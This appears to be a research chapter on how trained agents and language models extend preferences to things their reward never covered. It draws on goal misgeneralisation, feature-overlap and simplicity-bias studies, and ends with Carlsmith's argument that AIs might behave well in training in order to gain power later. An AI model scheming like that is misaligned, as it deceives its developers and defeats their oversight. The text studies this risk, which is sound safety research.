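A cautious default can also spread to problems the model is able to solve. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a small model that earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost points for a wrong answer. When the penalty was below a certain level, the model kept answering nearly everything. At four times that level, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every one that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

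### Agents in unfamiliar situations

Choosing an answer to a question takes one step, while the delivery agent makes 200 moves in a row. Kang and colleagues left open how reversion would work in tasks with many steps, for agents that learn by imitation as well as by reinforcement.

Related evidence comes from robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested several that succeeded at over 90% of a standard set of simulated tasks. One task was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped the air where the bottle had been. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters.

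These robots carried out a complete routine that suited the scene they had trained in. If they had reverted to a constant output, they would have made the average training movement in any scene. They probably didn't revert because most of the scene was still familiar, so the signal never faded and they did what usually went with that view.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) similarly found that robots nearly always performed the original task when the instruction named a different object in the same scene. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) also found that robots mostly kept to the original target. But random sentences reduced the success of all four models it tested, so the instructions had some influence.

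None of these robots learned from a reward in the tests described, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that did. *XQCfD* (2026) is closer to reinforcement learning. Its method requires an agent that chooses evenly among all actions in unfamiliar situations. To achieve this, it uses features whose similarity depends only on the distance between two situations, so a situation far from the training data resembles nothing in it. The need for this design suggests that ordinary agents don't reliably choose evenly in unfamiliar situations.

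### What reversion means for preferences

Suppose the delivery agent does revert to the optimal constant solution in the park. If its network gives every action the same value, the agent is indifferent between felling trees and sparing them. But the constant solution can give each action a different value, as it did in the abstention test. If going forward was worth 6 on average in training, turning 5 and waiting 3, the agent will go forward every time, and its running saw will cut a straight path through the oaks. It has no preference about oaks, because it would do the same to pines or a fence. If waiting had the highest average, it would spare the trees, although a robot that stops in the middle of a road can also do harm.

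Reversion also complicates the test for indifference. An indifferent agent should take whichever route has an extra parcel. If the whole scene is so strange that the network's output no longer depends on it, the agent won't respond to the parcel either, and its choices will look like a preferential gap. Indifference to trees requires the signal from the trees to fade while the signal from the parcel remains. Kang and colleagues measured one prediction for each whole image or review, so we can't tell from their results how often this happens when only part of a scene is strange.

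The signal from the trees may not fade. The agent sees the park through features it learned in town, and if one of them responds to the greenery around customers' houses, it will respond to an oak as well. Reversion requires an input whose features are unfamiliar to the network. A new object that produces familiar features doesn't meet that condition, and neither did speckled noise for a network that detected wrinkles. Reversion also doesn't easily explain why Brown and Young's maze agents had consistent preferences between shapes they had never met.

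## How shared representations spread preferences to new things

The linear agent described earlier had a separate weight for trees, which training never changed. A network that takes camera images as input has no such weight. It converts each image into a list of internal numbers, and the same numbers help it recognise parcels, hedges and oaks. These numbers form a shared representation, a set of internal features that a network uses for several things.

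Suppose the delivery agent describes everything it sees with two numbers. It represents a parcel as (1, 0) and a tree as (0.6, 0.8). The agent multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a value. If both weights start at zero and training rewards each parcel with 1, the weights end at (1, 0). A tree is then worth 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, although training never involved a tree. Two trees are worth 1.2, so the agent would give up a parcel to get them.

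The 0.6 is an extrapolated preference, and its size depends on how much the two descriptions overlap. If a tree were (−0.6, 0.8), it would be worth −0.6 and the robot would avoid it. If a tree were (0, 1), the robot would be indifferent. A weight that training never changes can also contribute. If the second weight starts at −0.5, it stays there, and a tree is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Weight decay would shrink the −0.5 towards zero, but it can't remove the 0.6, because each parcel pushes the first weight back up. To cancel the 0.6, the robot would have to visit the park during training and earn nothing for trees. The second weight would then settle at −0.75, which contributes −0.6 to a tree's value.

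The same rule holds for networks in general. A training step on one input x_u also moves the output z for another input x_o, by an amount that depends on

K(x_o, x_u) = ∇z(x_o) ∇z(x_u)ᵀ.

Here ∇z(x) lists how much the output for x would change if each weight changed slightly. K is large when the same weights matter in the same way to both inputs, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) interprets it as a model-specific measure of similarity. For the two-number agent, the slopes are the numbers that describe the object, so K for a tree and a parcel is 0.6. In a deep network, the slopes change as the weights change. The thesis mostly relies on a weaker assumption, that the ranking of these influences stays fairly stable during training.

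### What the maze agents preferred

Brown and Young trained maze agents to reach one kind of object and then measured their preferences among 24 kinds, which shows how far a preference spreads. Every episode used a new 8 × 8 maze, which the agent saw as an image. Each goal was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring. Twelve agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps. Another 96 trained for a further 3 million steps on a second goal. The remaining 190 trained with distractors in at least some of their mazes.

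The tests added a colour (green) and two shapes (a filled circle and a hollow diamond) that had never belonged to a goal. Distractors had sometimes been green, but no agent had ever encountered either shape. In the pairwise tests described earlier, the agents' preferences were still fairly consistent, and they depended on what each agent had trained on.

Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red things of any shape. But an agent trained on a red diamond mostly preferred red things, and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature, and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Training on one feature also raised or lowered the value of features the goal didn't have, which Brown and Young call feature confusion.

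An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds. Such lasting preferences sometimes helped the agents learn. Performance often fell when the goal changed, but in some runs it didn't, because the new goal had a feature the agent already preferred.

Preferences did spread to unfamiliar objects, but for most objects they were too weak to make the agents walk over to them. Most objects had average scores below zero, where zero is the score for reaching nothing, so an agent in a maze with an unfamiliar object would usually let the time run out. Agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more objects.

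### A model of how values spread

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a model with far fewer numbers than the networks. It describes each object by a list φ of ten ones and zeros, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a one for "red", a one for "cross", and zeros elsewhere. The agent's preferences come from a list w of ten hidden numbers, and a ten-by-ten table S converts them into values for the features. The value of an object is

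V = φ·Sw.

An agent alone with the object reaches it with probability P = e^V / (1 + e^V), which is 50% when V is zero.

In the model, training on a goal increases the quantity

J = P + τh(P), with h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P).

The first term favours reaching the goal. The second favours some randomness, since h is largest when P is one half, and τ sets its strength. The slope of J with respect to w works out as

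(1 − τV) P(1 − P) Sᵀφ.

Everything before Sᵀφ is a single number, so each update moves w along the direction Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The updates stop when V reaches 1/τ. If w₀ is the list before training, the list at the end is

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The numerator is the gap between the goal's starting and final values. The denominator, the squared length of Sᵀφ, makes the step exactly long enough to close that gap.

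Since w has moved, the values of other objects change as well. For an object with features φ′, the change is

(1/τ − φ·Sw₀) × (φ′·SSᵀφ) / (φ·SSᵀφ).

The fraction plays the same role as the 0.6 for trees. SSᵀ is a table of overlaps between features, so training on a goal raises the value of another object in proportion to its overlap with the goal. In the published table, the overlap of cross with itself is 8.9, compared with 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. These values fit the agents' behaviour, including that of the red diamond agent, whose choices depended more on red than on diamond. Circle has a positive overlap with diamond (1.3), probably because both are solid shapes that look alike in small images, and a negative overlap with cross (−0.9).

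Indifference can spread the same way. When a maze contains a distractor, each update in the model also pushes w away from the distractor's direction. Teaching an agent to ignore a blue ring therefore lowers the value it assigns to objects whose representations overlap with the blue ring's, even if those objects never appeared in training.

Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a common starting value for w to all the agents at once, using 57 parameters for 298 agents. They measured error as the KL divergence between the predicted and actual shares of episodes that ended at each object or at neither. The full model gave an error of 0.151, compared with 0.368 when every outcome was assigned the same probability and 0.204 when only the last stage of training counted. Removing the overlaps between different features raised the error to 0.177, so including feature confusion in the model improves its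 predictions.

When the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages, with an error of 0.185, about half that of uniform guessing. But S comes from agents' choices between these same features, including circles, so to predict preferences about an entirely new shape, someone would first have to estimate its overlaps with the old ones.

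### The same last goal, different preferences

The published parameters are τ = 0.698, a starting value of −0.372 for each hidden number, and the table S. The values below are calculated from these parameters, assuming training has fully converged, rather than measured in real agents. Reaching nothing has a value of zero.

| Object | Before training | After a red cross | After a red diamond, then a red cross |
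|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | −1.38 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | −1.19 | 0.57 | −0.79 |
| Red circle | −2.11 | −1.31 | 0.68 |
| Green circle | −1.78 | −1.92 | −1.44 |

Training on a red cross raises its value from −1.38 to 1/0.698 = 1.43, a gain of 2.82. The red cross has an overlap of 12.57 with itself and 7.87 with a blue cross, so the blue cross gains 2.82 × 7.87 / 12.57 = 1.76 and ends at 0.57. The red circle has an overlap of 3.55 with the red cross and gains 0.80. The green circle has a slightly negative overlap, −0.59, and loses 0.13.

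An agent with these values would go to a lone blue cross 64% of the time, although its training rewarded only red ones. In a maze with both the red and the green circle, it would reach neither in 71% of episodes, the red one in 19% and the green one in 10%. Before training, the green circle had the higher value, so training on a red cross reversed the ranking of two objects that the agent had never seen.

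A delivery agent with a ranking like this might usually ignore trees, but the ranking could still decide which of two equally quick routes it takes if one damages oaks and the other damages pines.

The last column of the table shows the values when the agent is first trained on a red diamond. That stage raises the red cross to −0.04, because both objects are red. The second stage then has to raise the red cross by only 1.47, about half as much as before, so crosses gain less. The blue cross ends at −0.79, and the agent usually ignores it. The red circle ends at 0.68, partly because of its overlap with the diamond, and the agent usually goes to it. Both training histories end with the same goal at the same value, but they produce opposite preferences between a blue cross and a red circle.

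The real agents showed a similar effect. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agents valued its new feature much less than if the two goals had shared nothing, and they valued the shared feature more. Swapping the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably, but order had little effect across the whole dataset.

A calculation like this also relies on the model's assumption that the values of an object's features add up. An agent that wanted red crosses, but not red things or crosses in general, wouldn't fit that assumption. Brown and Young estimated how much error the assumption adds by fitting values directly to each agent's choices. The lowest error was 0.125 with one value per feature and 0.092 with one value per object, so some preferences did depend on particular combinations. Combinations probably matter more outside a maze, where a tree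 can be valuable in a park and a nuisance on a railway line.

### Whose idea of similarity?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem, which shared the line's colour, and a red line, which shared its shape. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. If the developers had wanted it to seek lines, the researchers treat this as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In Brown and Young's maze, by contrast, shape usually outweighed colour.

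In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) traced the agent's preference partly to how it receives colour. A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow combines red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid, or both. If it uses only the green grid, a yellow line and a green line look the same to it, while a red line is much harder to see.

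Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a simpler maze, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Most agents chose a yellow gem over a red line. When the line was green instead, many chose the line, but others still chose the gem. In a further experiment with plain black backgrounds, the researchers had 100 new agents choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape depended largely on which of the image's colour grids the agent had happened to learn to use.

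In terms of the two-number agent, the seed changed the description of each object as well as the weights. Every agent received the same kind of reward for the same yellow line, and most were about equally good at reaching it. They differed in which other objects' descriptions overlapped with the line's, and no one could have detected this by watching them reach yellow lines.

Rarer differences appeared among 512 agents trained on a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently. Another did worse than random movement when both lines used a single colour grid, but strongly preferred purple lines.

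This matters for Brown and Young's results because they trained each agent with a single seed. They argue that the many combinations of colours and shapes partly make up for this. That seems reasonable for averages, such as the greater influence of shape, since an odd agent would have little effect on them. But any one agent could still be the one in 500. They also used only one network design, a small convolutional network, and one reinforcement learning algorithm. Earlier research found that convolutional networks tend to sort images by shape, so the 8.9 for crosses may not carry over to other designs. These choices affect the particular overlaps more than they affect the general rule that preferences spread along overlaps.

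### Overlaps inside language models

A network might also have a shared representation of value itself. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had two language models choose between pairs of tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, and used the choices to score each task. They then looked for a direction in the models' activations (the internal numbers a network computes as it reads) that would predict the scores.

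One direction predicted scores for many kinds of task. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the fitting, the predictions for that topic correlated with the actual scores at 0.83 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.87 in Qwen-3.5-122B. In Gemma, they also added the direction to the activations for the first of two tasks and subtracted it from those for the second. As they varied the strength from negative to positive, the share of choices for the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

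If a network chooses between things by such a direction, a new thing has a value to it whenever the thing's representation has a component along that direction. The network would be exactly indifferent only if that component were the same for every option. The experiment is still only indirect evidence about unrewarded variables. The two models had surely read about all the topics during pretraining, so we can't tell whether their preferences on a topic came from its overlap with rewarded ones.

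Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested the spread of preferences more directly. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For each of 49 values, they trained separate copies of four open models to follow it, using two training methods. They then gave every copy thousands of dilemmas in which two values favoured different actions, and measured how its support for each of the 66 had changed. A score of 0.5 for an untrained value means training closed half the remaining distance to always following it, and a score of −1 means the model stopped following it altogether.

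They compared several ways of predicting these changes, including how similar the written descriptions of two values are and how similar the model's activations are when it acts on each value. They scored each method by how closely its ranking of the changes matched the actual ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The descriptions scored 0.05, while the best methods based on activations scored 0.45. The highest possible score was about 0.89, because the similarity between two values is the same in both directions but the effect of training needn't be.

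Reading the descriptions would therefore have been almost no help in predicting which values would change together. Internal overlap is a much better predictor, but 0.45 still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Liu and colleagues found that the pattern of overlaps was similar in all four models, with an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods. In the maze agents, by contrast, a new random seed could change which objects looked alike. Language models may agree more because they learn from much the same text, which constrains which things they treat as similar far more than a yellow line does.

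A network can pick up a preference from data that have nothing to do with it, and the preference can spread to related things. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, told a language model that it loved a certain colour and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on these lists, without the instruction, and asked the copy for its favourite colour. When the first model had been told it loved emerald, the training increased the copy's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald".

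They repeated this with 30 colours, 30 animals and 30 cities, on several models and with other kinds of data, including computer code. In all 30 sets of conditions, the preference spread more to items in the same group, such as other shades of red, than to items outside it. In 75% of 900 cases, at least one other item gained more than the one the first model had been told to love. The linear account allows this, even though the preference spreads by resemblance. If a parcel is represented as (1, 0) and a large crate as (1.5, 0.2), training that gives the parcel a value of 1 gives the crate a value of 1.5.

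To check whether internal overlap could explain the pattern, Zhao and Zhong recorded how the instruction to love a colour changed the first model's activations. They added a fraction of that change to the original model while it answered questions about colours, and noted which answers became more likely. Across twelve settings, including three with trees as the favourite things, the results correlated with the effects of training on the unrelated data, with coefficients between 0.35 and 0.81. This evidence is only correlational. Both models in each pair also started from the same weights, so the effect may be weaker or absent between different models.

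The spread also changed as training went on. Before training, the model nearly always favoured blue. After 43 steps, the probability of "blue" had fallen for 29 of the 30 colours, and most other answers had become more likely whatever the first model's favourite was. The effects of different favourites separated only later. With vermilion as the favourite, red, scarlet, crimson and vermilion all gained about equally in the first 50 steps. By the end, red had gained far more than the others, and vermilion had gained almost nothing. More training made the effects more specific but didn't bring the copy's preference closer to the colour the first model had been told to love.

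## Which of several equally good rules a network learns

Overlapping features explain how a preference spreads once a network has it. But the network first has to learn one of several rules that earn the same reward, such as aiming at parcels or at door lights. Which rule it learns depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method pick one rule over others that fit the same data. Researchers have mostly studied simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple rules before, or instead of, complex ones that fit as well.

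### Measuring simplicity

One measure of a rule's complexity is its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity (K), which is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the rule. No method can calculate K for every rule, so researchers usually estimate it by listing the rule's outputs and seeing how far a compression algorithm can shrink the list.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, compared description length with a second measure, the share of random weight settings that produce the rule. Their small network had seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. Seven inputs allow 128 combinations, and a rule gives an answer for each, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If all of them were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly compute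 ten billion different rules. Instead, some rules came up again and again, and the common ones were all simple. This fits an upper limit on a rule's probability,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on the rule. If a is 1, ten extra bits of description lower the limit by a factor of about 1,000.

Developers train their networks rather than drawing weights at random, but *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which the two methods favoured much the same rules. The researchers also weakened the bias toward simple rules by widening the spread of starting weights, which makes complex rules more common in networks with one type of unit. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. When the correct rule was simple, networks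 with the usual bias did much better than those with the weakened bias. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ rules that fit the training data did no better than chance.

Even the weakened bias made the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule. This wasn't enough to offset the growth in the number of rules, which doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In networks with the usual bias, the probability of each rule roughly halves with each extra bit, which cancels the doubling. Any one simple rule is then far more likely than any one complex rule, but each level of complexity has about the same total probability.

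Suppose the delivery agent judges an outcome from two yes/no facts, whether it delivered a parcel and whether it felled an oak. In training it never felled an oak, and an outcome was good exactly when it had delivered a parcel. Four rules fit this training, and the shortest is that an outcome is good if there was a delivery. The second requires a delivery and no felling, the third requires at least one of the two, and the fourth requires exactly one. If each of these three takes three more bits than the shortest rule, each is an eighth as likely, and the shortest rule has a probability of 1/(1 + 3/8) = 73%. If each takes only one more bit, the shortest rule has a probability of 40%. Indifference to oaks is the most likely result in both cases, but in the second case the agent probably cares about oaks in some way.

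The experiments are only a rough guide to such an agent. They left out combinations at random, whereas the delivery training left out every case with a felled oak. They also recorded only yes-or-no answers, so they would not detect a small leftover weight on oaks unless it changed an answer.

### When one feature is enough

The door light is a different problem, because a rule about lights needn't be any longer than a rule about parcels. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens when several features predict the answer equally well. It measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the two classes. One cut is enough if all the positive examples lie to the right of a point and all the negative ones to the left, while classes that alternate in five bands need four cuts.

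In one dataset, each example had one simple feature and 49 complex, five-band features, and every feature predicted the class perfectly. After training, the researchers shuffled the simple feature between examples, and the networks' performance fell to chance. When they shuffled all 49 complex features instead, neither the networks' answers nor their confidence changed. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Yet when the researchers removed the simple feature before training, the networks learned the complex ones and made no errors.

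Image networks behaved the same way. Each picture had a handwritten 0 above a photo of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photo of a truck. Four standard networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photos alone.

Shah and colleagues prove that, in a small network with one simple feature and one complex, three-band feature, the weights on the complex feature barely move from their starting values, even though that feature varies and predicts the answer perfectly. The likely reason is that updates shrink as the error shrinks, so a feature learned quickly leaves little error for the others to correct. In the linear agent described earlier, a light twice as strong as the parcel took 80% of the value, whereas in these networks the simple feature took almost all of it. A delivery agent trained like this could end up indifferent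 to parcels, even though its reward depended only on them.

The networks preferred a simple feature even when it predicted less well than the complex ones. When the simple feature was right 95% of the time and the complex features were always right, the networks used only the simple one and got about 95% of new examples right. They got over 98% of the training examples right, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions. Changing the learning rate and other training settings didn't help, and neither did averaging several networks.

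### How more data changes the choice

More recent work suggests that the preference for a simple but imperfect feature depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training data in as few bits as possible. The preferred rule p is the one with the lowest value of

L(p) + N × D(p),

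where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule's predictions are imperfect.

Suppose a rule about door lights takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.2 bits per delivery because the lights are a little unreliable. A rule about parcels takes 1,000 bits, with nothing extra per delivery. After 1,000 deliveries the totals are 300 and 1,000 bits, so the network prefers the lights rule. The totals are equal at 4,500 deliveries, and after that the network prefers the parcel rule.

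Marty and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. The digit's colour was easy to use but unreliable. A small watermark could be very informative, but only to a network that had memorised many random patterns. As the amount of data grew, networks switched from colour to the digit's shape in one set-up, and from shape to the watermark in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the real networks switched gradually. More data can therefore move a network towards or away from the feature its developers intended.

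This result may be compatible with the 2020 experiments. Those networks had enough data to learn the complex features on their own, but perhaps not enough to make switching to them worthwhile.

When the light comes on at every delivery and never otherwise, neither rule needs extra bits. The light rule then stays 900 bits ahead however long training lasts. More shifts of the same kind therefore can't make the agent prefer parcels, but a few broken lights could. If the light fails at 1% of deliveries and each failure adds 10 bits to the light rule, the parcel rule catches up after 9,000 deliveries, about 90 of them with a broken light.

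### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

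An agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects means little without a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It missed the relocated coin in about 41% of them, while a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right missed it in 44.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was good at avoiding monsters and pits. Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with ones that couldn't see the coin. Theirs missed it somewhat less often, so they may have been weakly attracted to coins.

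When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents skipped the coin much less often, and they skipped it even less when the share was larger. The compression account would roughly predict this, since each of those levels makes "go right" a worse rule.

Small variations in position helped less. In a maze version, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training, and the agents still went to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. When the researchers trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large. For the delivery agent, a few broken lights would probably do more to separate lights from parcels than lights that come on a second late.

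The CoinRun network's two outputs also learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, but the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to go right and the critic to value the wall, although both used the same internal features and learned from the same rewards.

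### Things that were only useful

Some unrewarded things are useful for getting the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a small game, *Monster Gridworld*, in which an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but they protect the agent and destroy the monsters that hit it. Agents trained in games of 25 moves almost always had monsters around them. When these agents played games of 200 moves, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained in games of 100 moves had seen stretches without monsters, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

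Langosco and colleagues found something similar in agents that were rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

In both games, the agents seem to have learned a rule that lacked a condition, such as "while there are monsters". *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from 2022, suggests that this happens because a rule without the condition needs fewer weights to have particular values. In a network with only three weights, fixing one would leave a plane of possible settings, while fixing two would leave only a line, which training is less likely to reach. The same argument would favour goals without limits of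 time or place. The post presents this as an untested guess, and one commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

Another of the 2022 games fits either explanation. Agents earned rewards for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. The agents first learned to chop wherever they could, and in most copies of the game they cut down every tree. It took a long period with almost no reward before they learned to leave trees standing when there were few. So the agents started with an unconditional rule and added the condition when lacking it reduced their reward. The delivery agent would get no such correction for collecting something useless if doing so never slowed down a delivery.

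A language model can also pick up an overly simple rule from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Shah, Varma and colleagues showed a model with 280 billion parameters ten worked sums, each with two unknown numbers that the model had to ask about. The model then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. All ten examples fit both the rule "ask for the unknown numbers" and the rule "ask at least one question before answering".

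### When the seed decides

When two rules are about equally easy to learn, the random seed may determine which one a network learns, as it did for the agents that could find a yellow line by its red or its green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in all and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first had to correct a flaw in the original maze. The game shrinks each picture before the agent sees it, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. The original agents' strong preference for a yellow gem over a red line may therefore have come partly from gems being easier to see. They redrew the objects so that both were always visible, and the preference mostly remained. Several agents had no preference, even though they moved through the maze just as competently as the others.

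The agents' preferences also depended on the background. On the original textured backgrounds, agents chose the line over the gem much more often when the line was green than when it was red, but on plain black backgrounds the difference was much smaller. The researchers suspect that the textures had made one colour channel more useful than the other for finding the line. If so, backgrounds unrelated to the reward influenced what the agents later preferred.

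The colour explanation didn't fit every agent. One preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold for the same model retrained with a new seed.

### Simple for a person, simple for a network

The length of a goal's description in English is an unreliable guide to which goal a network will learn. "Get the coin" is about as short as "go right", but a network has to detect coins to follow the first, while it can follow the second by detecting only obstacles. Similarly, "yellow" is a single word, but the maze agents saw the color in two separate channels. This is a problem for any argument that a network will probably have some goal because the goal is easy to state, including arguments that AIs will secretly scheme against their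 developers.

Technical measures don't fully agree with one another either. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several, including compressed length and the size of the smallest logical formula, and found that they were correlated but differed in which regularities they detected. Marty and colleagues define L(p) relative to a particular learner. They estimate it by training a network on more and more examples and adding up the extra prediction error before its performance levels off. A rule is simple in this sense if that network learns it quickly. They add that pretraining lowers L(p) for complex rules, because the network already contains some of the structure those rules involve.

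Even the direction of the bias can change with the network's design. A network's activation function determines how each unit responds to its total input, and most networks use ReLU or something close to it. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a program search for the activation function that worked best for each task. For classifying images, it found functions about as good as ReLU. For predicting numbers, working with tables of data and doing modular arithmetic, it found functions that made networks learn more complex rules and perform better. On one arithmetic task, the network learned about ten times faster than with ReLU.

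They also repeated the test with digits and photos in the same picture, using ten classes. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digits and did no better than chance on the photos. One of the new activation functions shifted the networks towards the photos, though with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digits. The search for that function required pictures in which only the photo predicted the class, so someone had to know beforehand which feature the network should use. These networks were small, and Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds to the basic preference for simplicity.

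For trees, the argument from simplicity still holds despite this objection if the network represents trees separately from everything it was rewarded for. Whatever the network's design, a rule that takes trees into account then needs an extra connection from trees to the agent's choices, so simplicity favours indifference to them. But if the agent learned to head for greenery because customers had hedges, the simple rule already includes trees. The agent would need an exception to ignore them, so simplicity favours a preference for trees.

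If networks favor simpler rules, the agent may come to pursue whichever signal, the light or the parcel, is easier for this particular network to learn. Developers can measure which is easier before they deploy the agent. They could train one copy in a town where only the lights predict the reward and another where only the parcels do, then compare how many deliveries each copy needs to learn. If the copy trained on lights needs far fewer, the original agent probably aims at lights. If the two numbers are close, the developers would need to test the agent itself, because a new random seed could reverse the result.

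## Whether learned goals reach beyond the times, places and scales of training

The delivery agent's reward counted only deliveries in one town within 200 moves, so parcels in the next city and parcels that arrive the day after a shift ends are unrewarded variables, as trees are. Simplicity usually favoured indifference to trees, which are a new kind of thing for the agent. Parcels are a familiar kind, so indifference to these ones requires an extra restriction on something the agent already wants.

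Suppose "in this town" and "before the shift ends" each take three extra bits to describe, and each extra bit halves a rule's probability. If the only possible rules are "deliver parcels" with neither, either or both of these restrictions, the unrestricted rule has a probability of 1/(1 + 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/64) = 79%, and the rule with both restrictions has about 1%. The wider goal is also more likely because the network probably represents a parcel in the next city almost the same way as one in this town.

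### The argument from missing restrictions

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, which requires goals that concern what happens after the training episode. He defines an episode as the period after an action in which training directly pressures the model to care about the action's results. If training runs from January to July, no episode can be longer than six months, because nothing that happens after training ends can affect the updates.

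Training that rewards a short-term goal can also fit a longer-term one. For example, an agent rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. If it never has to choose between coins now and coins later, the agent earns the same reward with either goal.

The central premise is that goals don't have time limits by default. Suppose a model gets five minutes to solve a maths problem. "Solve this problem" is a natural goal for it to learn, and under that goal a solution still matters after the five minutes are up. Developers would have to do extra work to make the model indifferent to later results, and they may not know how.

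Carlsmith adds that a network might learn a time limit in the wrong units. Training could teach it to finish within 200 moves or 100 clicks, but the time these take can vary, because a simulation can pause or change speed and a user can take a day to reply. A goal limited to 200 moves could therefore last for weeks. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode somewhat more likely.

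Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, extend the argument to places and scales. They think networks that cope with unfamiliar situations do so because they have learned concepts that still apply there, and that goals made of those concepts will probably apply there too. Their main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French too. They also suggest "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step".

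The French example shows that a behaviour can spread beyond the fine-tuning data, but the model may already have learned from pretraining how the two languages correspond. Following an instruction in French is also different from acting now so that somebody will follow instructions next year, and the argument depends on the network acting for distant results like that.

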